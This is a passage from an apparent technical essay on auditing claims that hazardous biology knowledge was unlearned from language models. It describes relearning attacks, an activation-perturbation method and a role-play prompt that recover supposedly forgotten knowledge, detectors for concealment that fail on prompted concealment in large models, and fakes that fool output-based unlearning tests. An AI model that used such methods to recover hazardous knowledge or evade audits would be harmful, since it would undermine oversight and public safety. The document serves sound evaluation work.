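Offline storage is a reasonable compromise. With the illustrative 2% yearly risk used earlier, keeping the original for five years carries a 9.6% chance of a breach. If encrypted storage with no network connection cut the yearly risk to 0.2% (also illustrative), the five-year figure would be 1.0%. A developer that still serves the original to approved virologists can't keep it offline, so it accepts the higher risk for as long as that service runs.

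The developer and the auditor could agree to keep the original offline until they have settled any dispute over the results, then review on a fixed date whether to keep it longer. By then, open models may be as capable, which would make the original less dangerous to keep. The developer can delete the suppressed and fine-tuned copies made for the audit as soon as the auditor has recorded the results, because it can make them again from the original.

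## When the unlearned model alone is enough

Some audits don't need the original checkpoint. If an auditor fine-tunes the unlearned model and it then scores far higher on hazardous biology than an ignorant model does after the same fine-tuning, the removal claim is false, because the unlearned weights gave the model a head start. In the illustrative learning curves, the unlearned model reached 58% after 100 steps and the ignorant model reached 35%. That gap refutes the claim whether the original model scored 65% or 90%.

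A pass is much weaker evidence than a fail. The weak test in the earlier illustration detected remaining knowledge 30% of the time, so a pass lowered the auditor's probability from 50% only to 41%. If that test gives a false alarm 1% of the time (also illustrative), a fail raises the probability from 50% to 97%. The auditor can check the false-alarm rate on models without the knowledge, but checking the detection rate requires a model that has it.

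*SMS* (2025) writes the requirements for a test as two conditions. For a model $M$, an unlearning procedure $\mathcal{U}$ and the data to erase $D_e$, a verification method $\mathcal{V}$ must satisfy

$$\mathcal{V}(M,D_e)=1\quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal{V}(\mathcal{U}(M),D_e)=0,$$

where 1 means that the method detects the data. A useless method that always returned 0 would meet the second condition for every model, and an auditor who tests only the unlearned model can't rule that out.

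Unlearned models often fail when attacked. Che and colleagues report successful attacks on all eight unlearning methods they tested, though for TAR the small rise in score could have come from better guessing. It therefore makes sense for auditors to attack the unlearned model first and ask for the pre-unlearning checkpoint only if the unlearned model passes.

### Drawing out answers with noise

A differently worded question is sometimes enough to refute the claim that a model has forgotten something. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines a Llama-2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. When asked who the headmaster of Hogwarts is, the model denied that there was such a character, but when asked who Albus Dumbledore is, it replied that he is the headmaster of Hogwarts.

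They also introduced a method called activation perturbation, which works on the unlearned model alone:

1. Put a question to the model and record its activations.
2. Add a little random noise to the numbers that represent the sensitive words, such as "Harry Potter", and record the activations again. Repeat this several times.
3. Subtract the average of the noisy activations from the original question's activations.
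4. Add this difference to the model's activations while it writes its answer.

The noise is meant to make the question less recognisable as a forbidden one, so that the difference captures the model's reaction to the forbidden words. Random noise also can't supply the answer, unlike a prompt optimised to produce it, so when the Harry Potter model named Dumbledore with this method, the name almost certainly came from its weights.

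The table compares the method with a prompt that tells the model to play an obedient machine. The score is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the response in the right order.

| Forgotten material and method | Original | Unlearned | With role-play prompt | With activation perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, replaced keywords | 0.973 | 0.568 | 0.779 | 0.650 |
| 30 real people, gradient ascent | 0.794 | 0.274 | 0.157 | 0.538 |
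| 30 real people, refusal training | 0.794 | 0.456 | 0.805 | 0.525 |
| 30 real people, NPO | 0.794 | 0.869 | 0.861 | 0.941 |
| 5% of TOFU's authors, NPO | 0.732 | 0.264 | 0.268 | 0.266 |

Activation perturbation recovered the most after gradient ascent, while the role-play prompt worked far better on the model trained to refuse. An auditor should try both.

The NPO model that was supposed to forget 30 people gives reason to doubt the score itself. It scored higher than its original before anyone attacked it, and unlearning those people can't have taught it more about them. It may have given longer answers, since this measure doesn't penalize extra words. All 12 unlearned versions of a second model, Phi-3-mini, also scored above their original. Someone with only the unlearned models would have had no reason to suspect a problem with the score.

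The pass on TOFU can't be interpreted, because either the facts were gone or the method was too weak to find them. The experiment didn't include a model that had never learned the facts or one that had been deliberately made to suppress them. The researchers also needed the original models to choose their questions. For Harry Potter, they kept only 35 questions, which either the original or the unlearned model answered correctly, but not both.

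### Detecting that unlearning took place

Another kind of test checks whether a model has gone through unlearning at all. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (Chen, Pal and colleagues, 2025) applied RMU and NPO to four open models, using the WMDP material. It then trained a classifier on answers from each original and its unlearned version to tell which of the two had written an answer. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on new questions, where guessing would get 50%.

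| Model | RMU, hazard questions | RMU, general exam questions | RMU, everyday chat | NPO, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 90.6% | 53.7% | 50.1% | 99.2–99.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.2% | 78.9% | 67.6% | 99.7–100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.1% | 76.9% | 65.1% | 99.4–99.7% |
| Yi-34B | 94.4% | 95.8% | 87.5% | 98.9–99.9% |

NPO is easy to detect because it damages answers even on unrelated subjects. RMU leaves most other answers fluent, so it is harder to detect from text, particularly in the smallest model. A classifier given the final activations instead of the text detected RMU at least 98% of the time for every model and question type.

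A trace proves that somebody altered the model, but it doesn't show how deeply. On Qwen2.5-14B, the NPO model still scored 39.4% on the hazardous biology questions, while the RMU model scored 29.7%. Yet the NPO model was easier to detect, as the classifier recognised it almost every time on general exam questions and recognised the RMU model only 76.9% of the time. An ideally unlearned model would behave like a retrained reference and might have no trace, so an auditor shouldn't count a missing trace against the developer.

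In an audit of hazardous knowledge, detecting a trace of unlearning adds little to asking the model the hazard questions, which would already expose a developer that had done nothing. Detection might help an auditor check whether the model serving the public is the unlearned one. But as Chen, Pal and colleagues point out, an attacker who can spot unlearned models knows which ones are worth the effort of relearning.

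### When a pass can stand without the original

An auditor can accept a passing result without seeing the original model if the developer claims only an absolute limit on what the unlearned model can do, the auditor has validated the test on another model that has the knowledge, and the people the unlearning is meant to stop will have only the unlearned model. All three conditions should hold, and each is open to a serious objection.

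An absolute limit is a claim such as "no more than 40% on these questions after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens". It makes no comparison with the original model, so testing the original can't confirm or refute it. The claim also doesn't depend on whether the knowledge is missing or merely hard to reach. This is an advantage because relearning speed can be misleading evidence of which is true.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters from scratch, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered out the most medical 20% of the training text. For some models, they also took one step of gradient ascent on a subset of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. They measured how much medical text each finished model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At the largest size, the filtered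 model needed 0.10 million tokens, a filtered model that had gone through RMU needed 0.15 million, and the model trained with gradient ascent steps needed 2.09 million.

The suppressed model had processed medical documents that the filtered model had not, yet it needed 20 times as much text to catch up. If an auditor used the filtered model as the baseline for having no medical knowledge, the suppressed model would appear to have even less. An absolute limit avoids this confusion because it concerns only what an attacker gets for a given effort.

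An attacker can use more tokens than the limit allows for. Even 2.09 million tokens is less than 1% of the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues used. Their attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, so a determined group could easily pay for several times as much computing. An attacker can also combine methods. None of their defences, including filtering plus circuit breaking, withstood fine-tuning combined with a prompt containing a passage with the answer. They add that a person who can find such a passage may gain little from the model. Still, the limit should state which attacks it covers, and its budget should be well above what likely attackers can afford.

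A limit is also useless if the auditor fine-tunes badly, because any model passes a poorly run attack. Glarou and Jaggi therefore gave each model the training settings that brought its medical knowledge back fastest. The auditor should do the same, after first showing that the attack works on another model that hides the knowledge.

A test validated on one model may not transfer to another, and the trace classifiers show how unpredictable this can be. One trained on the activations of Zephyr-7B was 98.9% accurate on Yi-34B. Another, trained on Llama-3.1-8B, was 99.6% accurate on its own model but only 52.4% accurate on Yi-34B, close to guessing.

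Concealment may be especially hard to detect in larger models. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) made models conceal a harmless topic, such as athletes or wars, either by training them or by giving them hidden instructions in the prompt. They trained a classifier to recognise concealment from short stories on unrelated subjects, then tested it on new models and topics. With models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, it was over 95% accurate on trained concealment but usually failed on prompted concealment. With Llama3-70B, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, it did no better than chance on prompted concealment, even when it had been trained on the same model's outputs.

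A relearning test should transfer better than these classifiers because the auditor trains the audited model itself and counts its correct answers, rather than looking for a signature learned from other models. Hidden instructions also aren't an obstacle, since an auditor who has the weights can run the model without them. But a model of a different design or size may need different training settings, and its unlearning method may hide knowledge in a way that the earlier models' methods didn't. A sensible auditor would validate the test on several open models of increasing size. If the detection rate falls as the models grow, the auditor shouldn't assume that the measured rate holds for a still larger one.

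The remaining requirement is that the auditor and the attacker start from the same unlearned model, as they do after an open-weight release. If the auditor attacks it at least as hard as anyone else will, the audit measures the danger directly, and comparing the model with the pre-unlearning checkpoint, which no attacker has, would add little.

However, attackers will have years to work on the model, using methods that nobody has invented yet, while the auditor has only weeks. The original would show how much a better attack might eventually recover. Without it, the auditor can allow for better attacks by assuming that the original contained a great deal of dangerous knowledge and insisting on a wide margin below any dangerous level. The requirement fails outright if the original is already public. For example, unlearning Zephyr-7B gives no protection against someone who downloads the ordinary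 version.

### When the auditor does need the original

A claim about how much knowledge the developer removed can't stand on the final score. In the experiments of Chen, Pal and colleagues, three models finished with nearly the same biology score after RMU:

| Model | Before RMU | After RMU | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.7% | 30.6% | 34.0 |
| Yi-34B | 74.0% | 30.8% | 43.2 |
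| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.5% | 29.7% | 50.9 |

An auditor can rank two unlearning methods from their final scores only if both methods started from the same model. Measuring how much each method lowered the score still requires the original. For example, Yi-34B scored 41.5% on MMLU after NPO, which could mean the model was weak to begin with. The original scored 72.4%, which shows that unlearning caused the drop.

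The auditor also needs the original when nobody knows how well the test works on this kind of model. This is likely with a leading closed model that is much larger than any open one or has an unusual design. In that case, a deliberately suppressed copy of the original is the best available positive control.

Suspicion of hidden knowledge is another reason, especially if the auditor sees only outputs. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) built fakes that imitate unlearning in image classifiers. To fake forgetting individual pictures, they left the model unchanged and had the system check each incoming picture against a list. For a listed picture, the system returned a stored prediction for another picture of the same class that the model had never trained on. To fake forgetting a whole class, they retrained only the final layer. Tests based on outputs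 accepted about 97% of the fakes.

Their own test runs the original and the submitted model on the same pictures and compares activations in four ways: which units are active, how far the activations have moved, which other pictures have similar activations, and how well the picture still fits among others of its kind. To pass, the submitted model must show clearly more change for the forgotten pictures than for retained ones on at least two of these measures. The test rejected more than 99% of the fakes without the auditor ever seeing the weights.

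But this test has a lenient standard for success. Zhou and colleagues count the method SCRUB as genuine unlearning, yet Siddiqui and colleagues found that models treated with SCRUB regained almost all their accuracy on forgotten pictures after fine-tuning. The test also assumes that the activations come from the submitted model. So even with the original model, an auditor can use the test to catch a developer that didn't change the model's internals, but not to show that the knowledge can't be recovered. The auditor would still have to run a relearning test.

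### An open-weight release with a fixed limit

Suppose a developer plans to publish an unlearned model of about 7 billion parameters. The developer promises that nobody who fine-tunes the model on up to 300 million tokens of biology text will get it above 40% on the 1,076 hazard questions of O'Brien and colleagues, with each answer scored separately. The model, the promise and the results below are illustrative.

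The auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Run the planned attack on the open circuit-broken model from O'Brien and colleagues, which has a similar size, and check that the hidden knowledge comes back.
2. Repeat this with models that hide the knowledge in other ways.
3. Attack the unlearned model with a range of training settings and take the highest score.

Suppose the highest score is 36%. The margin of error on 1,076 questions is about three percentage points, so the result stays below the promised limit of 40%, and the auditor can confirm this without the original model. The report should say that the model met the limit in testing, not that the knowledge is gone. If the score is 52%, the developer has broken its promise, and the auditor doesn't need the original model to show this either.

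Giving the auditor the unlearned weights seems harmless if the developer goes on to publish them. But if the model fails the audit and the developer cancels the release, the auditor still has a model with recoverable hazardous knowledge. It would be safer to run the attack on the developer's machines, or to agree beforehand that the auditor will delete the weights if the model fails.

### An API model and a claim of 95% removal

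Now suppose the developer in the opening case offers its model only through an API, an interface through which customers send questions, and says it has removed 95% of the hazardous knowledge. The figure could come from the two test scores and the 25% expected from guessing:

$$\frac{65-27}{65-25}=\frac{38}{40}=95\%.$$

The original model's 65% is in both the numerator and the denominator. If the original had scored 35%, the same unlearned model would count as 80% removal. An auditor who can query only the unlearned model can confirm its 27% score but nothing else.

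Confirming the 65% wouldn't be enough either, because the formula doesn't account for knowledge that fine-tuning can recover. In the illustrative learning curves, fine-tuning had recovered 77% of the knowledge after 100 steps, leaving only 23% unrecovered.

The auditor should therefore ask for the original model in this case, and for permission to have both models fine-tuned. Remote access is enough. If the developer refuses, the auditor should decline to confirm the 95% figure.

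The developer could instead make a narrower claim, such as that no prompt attack from an agreed set lets customers get more than, say, 35% of the questions right. The auditor could test that claim through the API alone. The claim wouldn't cover someone who steals the weights, and it would hold only while the developer keeps serving the same model.

### A model trained on filtered data

If a developer filters hazardous documents out of the data before training, no original checkpoint exists. The developer can claim that the model lacks the hazardous knowledge, but can't claim to have removed it. The auditor has to judge the finished model on its own, preferably against an absolute limit.

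A positive control then has to come from another model. O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered twin for comparison, which took a second full training run, while their filtering used less than 1% of the training compute. Companies are unlikely to pay for an unfiltered twin of their largest model, and the twin would be as dangerous as any original. Training two small models, one on the filtered data and one on the full data, would be a cheaper way to check both the filter and the test. The small unfiltered model would also be less dangerous, but the auditor would have to assume that the results carry over to the large model.

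The filter alone is weak evidence. The filtered models in *DETER* had lost a fifth of their training text and still caught up with the unfiltered ones after training on at most 130,000 tokens of medical text. That experiment measured the ability to predict medical text, which is probably easier to regain than the ability to answer hard questions. But the result is still a good reason to test the model instead of trusting a description of the filter.

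The auditor should also check that the developer filtered the training data rather than unlearning the knowledge afterwards. Fine-tuning the model on harmless text can help distinguish the two, since it undid circuit breaking but not filtering in experiments by O'Brien and colleagues. If a supposedly filtered model starts answering hazardous questions after training on Wikipedia, it probably learned the material earlier, and the auditor should ask the developer for the checkpoint from before that knowledge was suppressed.
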